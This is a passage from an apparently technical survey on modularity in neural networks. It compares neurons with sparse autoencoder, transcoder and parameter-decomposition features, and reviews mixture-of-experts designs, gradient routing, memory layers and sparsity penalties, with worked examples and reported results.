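To read a feature, a later layer can take the dot product of the activations with the feature's direction and apply ReLU. On plain French text, the dot product is 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the other two features, and ReLU turns the negative values into zero. On code with French comments, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 0.5 for French, 0.5 for code and 0 for law. If all three features are present, the activations cancel out and every reading is zero. Superposition therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together.

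Deleting neuron 1 removes French and weakens code and law by a quarter. Deleting neuron 2 leaves French intact but makes code and law indistinguishable. No choice of neurons to delete removes code alone. A program could do so by measuring the strength of the code feature and subtracting that much of its direction, which would leave plain French or legal text untouched. The three features are separable, although none of them has its own neurons.

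Elhage and colleagues found that training can produce such arrangements. Their toy model compresses a list of features x into a few numbers and then restores it, which *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) writes as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The off-diagonal entries of WᵀW measure how much the features interfere with each other. In the experiment, a model had to represent five features of different importance in two dimensions. When features were usually present, the model represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and did not represent the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

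Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their toy-model results carry over to real networks. Their main toy model only stores features, whereas a feed-forward layer also computes new ones. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), some families of tasks need a wider network to compute the answers than to store them, so real layers may have less room for superposition than the toy model suggests.

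### Why neurons are still a natural choice

Unlike the coordinates inside an attention head, neurons can't be rotated freely, and this works against superposition. For example, ReLU turns the activations (1, −1) into (1, 0). If they were first rotated by 45 degrees to (0, −1.41), ReLU would turn them into (0, 0), and no later layer could recover the information. This creates some pressure during training for features to line up with neurons. The residual stream has no activation function of its own, so it lacks this pressure.

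In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with coordinates of the feed-forward layer's output in Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to choose the right verb after phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". The team kept the units with the largest estimated effect and replaced the rest with their averages. They needed about 100 times fewer neurons than output coordinates, although the output is only a weighted sum of the neurons' values. With a better estimate of the effects, about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form. But the score depends only on the gap between the singular and plural verbs, so these neurons may do little more than carry grammatical number.

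Gating makes the neuron a less natural unit. When the gate is well above zero, the activation of a gated neuron is roughly (x·g)(x·u), which equals

¼[(x·(g + u))² − (x·(g − u))²]

The neuron therefore has large positive activations on inputs along g + u and large negative ones on inputs along g − u. With g = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1), the activation is 3.5 on the input (2, 2) and −3.5 on (2, −2). Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, count each gated neuron as two features for this reason.

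Ignoring the sign of a neuron's activation can hide specialisation. Suppose a neuron is strongly positive on French and strongly negative on Spanish. Deleting it harms both languages, and its average absolute activation, which selective pruning relies on, is high for both. By either measure the neuron looks shared, although each sign serves one language.

### What makes a neuron active

If features were spread over very many neurons, each neuron should also depend on very many earlier ones. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, tested this in four sizes of GPT-2 and in Qwen2.5-0.5B. A neuron's input is a sum of contributions from the token's own vector, earlier neurons and attention neurons. An earlier neuron with value v and activation a contributes a(k·v) to a neuron with key k, apart from a rescaling that depends on the token. The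 researchers ranked the contributors by

relevance = (k·v)² × Var(a)

where Var(a) is the variance of the rescaled activation over many texts. A contributor whose activation never changes scores zero, because it can't explain why the later neuron is active on some texts and not on others.

They kept the highest-ranking contributors for each neuron and replaced the others with their averages. When they kept the top 5%, the recomputed inputs still separated active from inactive cases with a score above 0.9 in most layers, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When they kept a random 25% instead, the score in each model's middle layer was only about 0.7 to 0.86.

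However, 5% is still roughly 2,150 inputs for the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small, which can read from about 43,000 earlier neurons and attention neurons. Far fewer matter at any one moment, since the results in the middle layers hardly changed when the researchers also averaged out all but the most active 5% in each earlier layer.

Random contributors are also a weak comparison. With random weights, one might expect all contributors to vary equally and their match with the key to follow a bell curve. The best-matching 5% would then still supply about 28% of the variation in a neuron's input. The reported scores are probably too high for this to explain them fully, but running the same test on an untrained network would show how much of the sparsity comes from training.

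Knittel and Pfister also applied the selections in every layer at once and measured perplexity. In the two smaller GPT-2 models, choosing contributors separately for each neuron kept a clear advantage over general pruning until only 5% to 10% of contributors remained. The advantage disappeared at around 15% in the two larger GPT-2 models and between 15% and 25% in Qwen, the only gated model. The kept contributors are sufficient, but the others may still matter. Knittel and Pfister didn't test whether neurons with similar contributors form groups. Such groups would be more direct evidence of modules that extend over several layers.

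### Three replacements for the neuron

Researchers who doubt that neurons are the right unit have tried three main alternatives.

| Method | Input | Training objective | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | A vector of activations, such as a layer's output | Copy the vector using few features at a time | An approximate copy |
| Transcoder | The vector that enters a feed-forward layer | Predict the layer's output using few features at a time | An approximation of the layer's output |
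| Parameter decomposition | The model's weights and sample texts | Split the weights so that each input needs few parts | Parts that add up to the weights |

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with one hidden layer, usually much wider than the vector it copies. For an input x, it computes

z = ReLU(xA + b) and x̂ = zB + c

and training minimises the copying error plus a penalty on the activations z. Each row of B is the direction of one feature. In the example with two neurons, an autoencoder with three hidden units could recover the separate directions for French, code and law. A module would then be a group of features that serve one function. But the autoencoder only sees the vector after the layer has computed it, so its features describe what the layer wrote and not which weights wrote it.

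Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, instead trained a wide network to imitate the whole feed-forward layer. In the form that *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) uses, the loss is

|x̂ − FFN(x)|² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

where a larger λ makes fewer features active. A transcoder feature has an input vector and an output vector, like a neuron. A group of such features could form a module in the transcoder, but the original layer may compute the same output in a different way. Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders for models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

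### How much the learned features add

Ye and colleagues used SAEBench, a set of automatic tests, to compare neurons with sparse autoencoders. The table shows results for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B.

| Measure | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder | Neurons | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance in the layer's output explained | 0.70 | 0.64 | 1 | 1 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
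| Accuracy of probes | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Target attribute changed | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.012 | – |
| Other attributes unchanged | 0.985 | 0.940 | 0.952 | – |
| Correlated properties separated | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Absorption measures how far a simple concept, such as words that start with "S", is split over several features. The probes predict properties such as sentiment from the features. The next two rows are for edits that should change one attribute of an entity, such as Japan's capital, without changing others, such as its continent. The last row is for properties that often occur together, such as gender and profession.

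Neurons explain all of the layer's output because they are the layer itself, while the two replacements leave at least 30% of its variance unexplained. The other differences are mostly small, but the tests are poor at telling the units apart. Probes are almost as accurate with random weights as with trained ones. Edits to any of the three kinds of unit almost never changed the target attribute, and an edit that does nothing also leaves other attributes unchanged. The autoencoder's clearest lead is in separating correlated properties, but the team found that score highly unstable.

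Another comparison gave a similar result. The annotator who found concepts in 8 of the 50 neurons also judged 50 features from each replacement, without knowing where any of the units came from. This annotator found concepts in 9 autoencoder features and 11 transcoder features. The transcoder also had 16 features that responded to surface patterns, compared with 6 for the autoencoder.

Despite the similar scores, most of the transcoder's features did not closely match any neuron. For 66% of them, no neuron's value vector had a cosine similarity of 0.3 or more with the feature's output vector, and only 3.2% had a match above 0.9. Ye and colleagues could not tell whether the transcoder had split neurons into simpler parts or learned features that the model doesn't use.

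Shabalin and Piotrowski found more agreement between features and neurons than Ye and colleagues did, in 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They looked for features whose input and output vectors both resemble those of one neuron, and compared each feature with both signs of the neuron. Ye and colleagues searched only for the highest similarity, so a feature that copied a neuron's negative side would have looked unrelated. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, copies of neurons made up 6% to 37% of the features, depending on the size of the model, but accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations. Such copies are much rarer in early layers.

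The remaining features were less reliable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. Each transcoder had about a million features, but only some 22,000 in one had a close match in the other. That is close to the layer's number of neurons, which is 20,480 if each sign is counted separately. They also compared how the transcoder's output and the layer's output respond to small changes in the input. Agreement was about 0.3, where 1 is perfect. The features that copy neurons, used alone, reached the same level, while the other features reached only 0.05.

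Two training runs of a transcoder can produce different features without either being wrong, because there are several ways to divide the same activity into features. But a group of features that disappears after retraining is a poor candidate for a module of the original model.

Learned features still capture some things that single neurons miss. For 1,500 common two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never was. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that also respond to unrelated things. The transcoder combined two to four neurons into features specific to red. This looks like real superposition, though Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the model itself represents such features.

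### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for parts in the weights, which training actually changes. The first version, introduced in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), divided a network into full-sized sets of weights that add up to the original. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) explains that it trained these sets so that each example needed only a few of them. Because this was expensive, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, developed a cheaper version that splits each matrix into simple pieces:

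W = w₁r₁ᵀ + w₂r₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Piece i writes wᵢ in proportion to how far the input points along rᵢ. The remainder Δ should be small and unnecessary. A neuron's value in the output matrix also has this form, so the method could return neurons if they were the best pieces.

A second network estimates which pieces are needed for each token. Removing any combination of the other pieces should then leave the model's predictions unchanged. If two pieces cancel each other out, removing both is harmless but removing only one is not, so both count as needed.

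Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a stricter version, in which an adversary searches during training for the removals that do the most damage. They used it on a language model with 67 million parameters and four blocks. It produced 9,972 pieces in use, of which about 205 were needed at each position. The original model's prediction error was 2.71. With only the needed pieces, the error was 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

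The decomposition is only partly faithful. Its predictions diverged from the original ones by 0.83 when the adversary searched for 20 steps and by 40 when it searched for 320, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of interference that would never matter in practice.

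The number of pieces in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 even when the team provided up to eight times as many, whereas the number of features transcoders used grew almost in proportion to their size. The method also works on attention, where one pair of pieces accounted for much of the attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. This fits the poor results of pruning whole heads.

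A module in this approach would be a cluster of pieces that the network tends to use on the same inputs, possibly across several layers. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a way to find such clusters but rarely used it, because single pieces were usually interpretable. So far they have mainly shown specialisation. They also assume that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input, and note that otherwise it could not be decomposed into separate functional units.

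In one test, researchers edited a component of a feed-forward layer that helps complete emoticons, so that the model would put an "o" after the colon. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. The researchers had chosen emoticons because only a few components seemed to handle them.

### How the unit changes the verdict

Neurons can make a model look less modular than it is, as with French, code and law. Learned features can have the opposite effect. Suppose a layer has a single neuron that responds to code in any of ten programming languages and always adds the same vector. A wide enough transcoder could replace it with ten features, one for each language, each adding that same vector.

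Each of the ten features would be active only on its own language and have an obvious description. Deleting the Python feature from the transcoder would harm performance only on Python. The features would therefore pass all three tests for a module, even though the original layer has nothing specific to Python. The stricter rule used in parameter decomposition would detect the split, because switching on the nine supposedly unneeded features for a Python text would make the output ten times too large.

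## Modules built in by design

So far, researchers have looked for modules in layers that nobody had designed to be modular. Engineers can also impose a division into modules during training. If the divided model works about as well as an ordinary one, modularity is achievable. That doesn't show that ordinary training tends to produce it, because the engineers imposed the division. Modules that appear without being imposed would be better evidence.

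### How a router divides the tokens

A mixture of experts fixes the groups of neurons in advance but leaves their functions open. In each such layer, a router gives every expert a score based on the vector x, and softmax turns the n scores into probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The layer computes only the k experts with the highest probabilities:

output = Σ pᵢEᵢ(x), summed over the k selected experts

With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 and k = 2, the layer returns 0.5E₁(x) + 0.3E₂(x).

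A router can come to rely on a few experts, because the ones it selects most often also get the most training. Designers therefore usually add a load-balancing loss:

L = n Σ fᵢPᵢ, summed over all n experts

Here fᵢ is the share of tokens sent to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router assigns to that expert. With four experts and one expert per token, L is 1 if the router uses them evenly and 4 if it always selects the same one with certainty.

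This loss can work against specialisation. Suppose one of the four experts handles mathematics, and a training batch contains a single document about algebra. Sending the whole document to that expert gives a loss of 4, while scattering its tokens over all four experts can lower the loss to 1. But if the batch contains four documents on different subjects, each document can go to its own expert and the loss is still 1. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) point out in *EMO* that the usual implementation computes the loss over only a few documents, which favours spreading each document's tokens over different experts.

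### What experts in trained mixtures respond to

Wang and colleagues trained a standard mixture of experts on 1 trillion tokens. For each token, the model uses 8 of the 128 experts in each layer, and about 1 billion of its 14 billion parameters are active. They took the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents and sorted the tokens into 32 clusters by their routing probabilities. A language model then named the clusters, and typical names were "prepositions", "proper names" and "definite articles". The tokens of a single document were spread over many clusters.

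Wang and colleagues report that earlier studies of the open models Mixtral and OLMoE also found that routing mostly follows the token itself or simple lexical cues. They also cite two sceptical studies from 2026. One found specialisation in only a tiny subset of experts. The other attributes routing largely to the geometry of the vectors, so an expert may serve a region of the vector space that matches nothing people can name. Even the functional experts that Zhang and colleagues found in Switch Transformer partly followed vocabulary.

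Experts in standard mixtures thus seem to correspond more to kinds of token than to topics or skills. Topics may still have a weaker influence, since clustering picks up the largest differences in routing first. In the model that Wang and colleagues trained, later layers matched human-labelled subject areas better than early ones.

Another experiment tested whether a subset of experts is enough for one subject. For each subject area in MMLU and a harder version of it, the experiment kept the experts that the router used most and deleted the rest. Keeping a quarter of the experts lowered the standard model's score by about 10 percentage points, and keeping an eighth lowered it by about 15. These are large losses for a model that scores 42.4% on MMLU, only about 17 points above guessing.

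### One pool of experts per document

EMO, Wang and colleagues' proposed model, has the same architecture but is trained with one added constraint. The router averages its probabilities over a whole document and selects a pool of experts with the highest averages. Each token in the document can use only experts from that pool. The training uses no subject labels for the documents. The pool size varies at random between documents so that the finished model works with subsets of experts of many sizes. The load-balancing loss is computed over a much larger set of documents than usual.

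| Measure | Standard mixture | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, all experts | 42.4% | 42.8% |
| GSM8K, all experts | 13.9% | 12.0% |
| Five text-generation tasks, all experts | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| Points lost with a quarter of the experts | About 10 | About 1 |
| Points lost with an eighth of the experts | About 15 | About 3 |

EMO's clusters had names such as "health, medical & wellness" and "US. politics & elections", and most tokens of a document fell into the same cluster. The performance of randomly chosen subsets of experts soon dropped to chance as the subsets became smaller, so the choice of experts matters. Five examples were enough to identify a good subset.

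The full model is slightly worse than the standard one on most measures, but the loss is small for such a large gain in modularity. The results show that a subset of experts is sufficient for its subject, but not that deleting the mathematics experts would remove the model's mathematical ability and leave its other abilities intact. Wang and colleagues suggest switching off experts for unwanted content, but only as a future use.

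The comparison also counts against the idea that training favours modules for topics. The standard model had the same data, the same 128 experts per layer and apparently the same wider form of load balancing, but its experts did not form usable subsets. This is only indirect evidence about dense layers, because they have no router.

### Experts assigned by label

A more direct approach is to choose each expert's specialty in advance. *DEMIX Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) replaced every feed-forward layer with eight experts, one for each source of text, such as court opinions, medical papers or Reddit comments. During training, a document's source label determines which expert processes the whole document, so the model needs no learned router. It also needs no load-balancing loss, because each expert receives the same amount of data.

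New text may have no label, so the model can weight the experts by how well they have predicted the text so far:

gⱼ = P(text | source j)P(source j) / Σ P(text | source i)P(source i)

If all sources are equally likely in advance, the medical expert gives the text nine times the probability that the legal expert does, and the other experts give it almost none, then the medical expert gets a weight of about 0.9 and the legal expert about 0.1.

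Removing a source means leaving out its expert and using the other seven. Gururangan and colleagues compared the resulting model with one that had never trained on that source. The table shows perplexity on the removed source for some of the eight sources, and the average over all eight.

| Source | All experts | Its expert removed | Never trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
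| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Product reviews | 20.5 | 39.0 | 43.0 |
| News articles | 18.9 | 26.7 | 25.0 |
| Average of all eight | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

On average, removing the expert brings the model 83% of the way to one that never saw the source. The model processes text that doesn't use the removed expert as before, because the rest of the model stays the same. But all sources share the attention layers and token vectors, so Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing the expert may leave some of the source's content in the model.

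The advantage of separate experts shrank as the models grew. At the smallest size, average perplexity was 18.4 with labelled experts and 19.9 for a dense model trained on equal amounts of each source. At the largest size, it was 13.8 with experts and 13.6 for the dense model, although the model with experts had over five times as many parameters in total. Labelled experts also did worse than an ordinary dense model on Reddit, news and general web text, which overlap with other sources. Using a weighted combination of experts lowered the largest model's perplexity to 13.4. Strict separation is therefore possible, but it offers little benefit over a dense model with enough capacity, and combining experts works better for text that spans several domains.

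### Experts modelled on brain networks

The labels can also describe kinds of thinking. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, divided small language models into experts for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world, each named after the function of a network in the human brain. They started from trained models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters and made four copies of every block. Training then had three stages:

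1. They trained the experts on 3,055 worked examples. GPT-4o had labelled each sentence of the answers with one of the four functions, and the labels decided which expert processed its tokens.
2. They froze the experts and trained only the router on the same examples.
3. They trained the whole model on 939,000 ordinary instruction examples, with the router free to choose.

The division largely survived the third stage, which used about 300 times as many examples as the first. The router's tendency to choose the social expert also correlated at up to 0.7 with human ratings of how much a sentence concerns mental states. The division's survival shows that an imposed split can be stable, possibly because an expert that starts out better at logic receives more logic problems and so stays better at them. This could happen even if training has no general tendency to create such experts.

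Removing the logic expert greatly reduced accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks, while removing the social expert slightly raised it. Removing the language expert substantially reduced performance on most benchmarks. The harm to mathematics depends on which expert is removed, but the evidence that the social expert is specialised is weaker because none of the four main benchmarks primarily tests social reasoning. On BBH, a collection of varied reasoning problems, the experts' contributions overlapped.

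AlKhamissi and colleagues duplicated whole blocks, so each expert contains attention as well as a feed-forward layer. At some model sizes, experts specialised less clearly when they contained only a feed-forward layer. The feed-forward layer alone may therefore not be the most natural module for these four functions.

### Choosing which neurons a text can change

All these designs limit which experts process a token. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, leaves the model's computation alone and limits which weights learn from a text. In simplified form, the update that a text t makes to neuron i is

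αᵢ(t) × the ordinary update

Ordinary training sets every α to 1. To confine knowledge of viruses to 80 neurons, an engineer would set α to zero for all other neurons on text about viruses. The 80 neurons still take part in processing every text.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They wanted the model to be bad at stories that mention forests or trees, which made up a fifth of the data. They added extra neurons, directed the learning from selected words in those stories to these neurons, and deleted them after training. A brief round of further training on the other stories repaired general damage to the model.

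When only some of the forest stories had labels, gradient routing removed more of the ability to predict forest stories than leaving the labelled ones out of training altogether. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to what they call absorption, in which the extra neurons learn about forests from the labelled stories and then help to predict the unlabelled ones. This leaves less error for the other neurons to correct, so they learn less about forests. A version with separate experts, as in DEMix, failed unless every forest story had a label, because its general expert had to process the unlabelled stories without help from the forest expert and so learned about forests itself. Gradient routing also made performance on the other stories somewhat worse.

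A test on a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters, gave less clean results. The team directed learning from 20 words such as "virus" and "vaccine" to 80 neurons in each of eight layers, then deleted those neurons. The table shows the resulting increase in prediction error.

| Text | After deletion | After repair and brief retraining on virology |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 1.687 | 0.182 |
| Virology, without the 20 words | 1.638 | 0.171 |
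| General educational text | 1.939 | 0.032 |

Deletion alone damaged general text more than virology, so at that point the neurons didn't pass the test of selective harm. The selective effect appeared only after 32 steps of training on general text. The team then retrained the model on two virology examples to see whether the ability would return easily, and a difference remained. The damage also extended well beyond the 20 words. But training on general text naturally repairs general text best, so finding out how much of the difference comes from gradient routing would require putting an ordinary model through the same deletion and repair.

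### Memories with a million entries

Another way to impose structure is to take the key-value account literally and build a layer with a very large number of entries, of which each token reads only a few. The difficulty is finding the matching keys without comparing the input with all of them. Guillaume Lample and colleagues solved this in 2019 with product keys. They split the query into two halves, q and q′, and store two lists of half-keys, c and c′. Every combination of one half-key from each list counts as a full key, with the score

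score(i, j) = q·cᵢ + q′·c′ⱼ

Two lists of 1,000 half-keys give a million full keys but need only 2,000 comparisons with half-length vectors. To find the best 32 keys, the layer takes the best 32 half-keys from each list and checks their 1,024 combinations. This cannot miss a better key, because if a half-key is outside the top 32 of its list, at least 32 others from that list would score at least as well when paired with the same other half. The layer then takes a softmax-weighted average of the 32 corresponding values.

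In 2024, Vincent-Pierre Berges and colleagues scaled memory layers to 128 billion parameters and reported the largest gains on factual questions. MemoryLLM's feed-forward layers receive only a token's context-free vector, so engineers can precompute the layers' outputs for every token in the vocabulary and look them up in a table.

Both designs leave most entries idle on any one input, which guarantees conditional use but not coherent function. With product keys, a fact can be spread over several of the 32 entries, and an entry can serve several facts. In a lookup table, each entry belongs to one token, so all subjects containing that token share it. The gains on factual questions show that a sparsely read store is useful for facts, but they don't show that a dense layer works like one.

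### Modules from a penalty on weights

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, come closest to testing what training does by itself, because they define no groups in advance. They trained a network with three layers of 300 ReLU neurons to calculate a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b) from two seven-digit binary inputs. The training loss was

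average error on the five rules + l × Σ|w|ᵞ

where the sum stands for a penalty on the network's weights, averaged within each matrix. With γ = 1 the penalty drives many weights to zero, while with γ = 2 it mostly makes them smaller.

To find the weights a rule depended on, the team deleted each weight in turn and measured how much the rule's output changed. They then kept roughly the most influential quarter of the weights in each matrix and deleted the rest. The reduced network still calculated that rule well, but calculated the other rules less well.

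That test is weaker than it looks because each rule has its own output units. The weights leading to the other rules' outputs don't affect the chosen rule, so the procedure deletes them all. This would ruin performance on the other rules even if the hidden layers were completely shared.

The measurements inside the network are better evidence. Shi and colleagues scored how concentrated each important weight's influence was on particular rules. In the deepest of the three hidden layers, the median score was 0.28 without a penalty, 0.48 with l = 1 and 0.88 with l = 5. The rules still shared much more of the first layer. With γ = 2, the deeper layers separated much less. A penalty that removes weights can therefore produce specialisation that nobody specified, at least when the tasks are clearly separate.

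The team also combined the extracted parts by giving a and b to the addition part, then giving a and the sum to the multiplication part. This produced a(a + b) without further training, which shows that the parts still compute their rules. But an undivided network that can add and multiply could do the same in two passes, so the result is little evidence of separate modules.

The team also trained a tiny transformer with the same kind of penalty and got similar results when they kept only one rule's weights, but they varied the strength of the penalty only in the plain network. Language models usually train with weight decay, which shrinks weights much as the penalty with γ = 2 does. The sparse activations that Li, You and colleagues found in T5 do not imply sparse weights, since a neuron can be idle on most inputs and still have thousands of non-zero weights. If the result carries over to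 language models, it suggests dense layers could become more modular under a different penalty, and that the usual one does little to encourage this.
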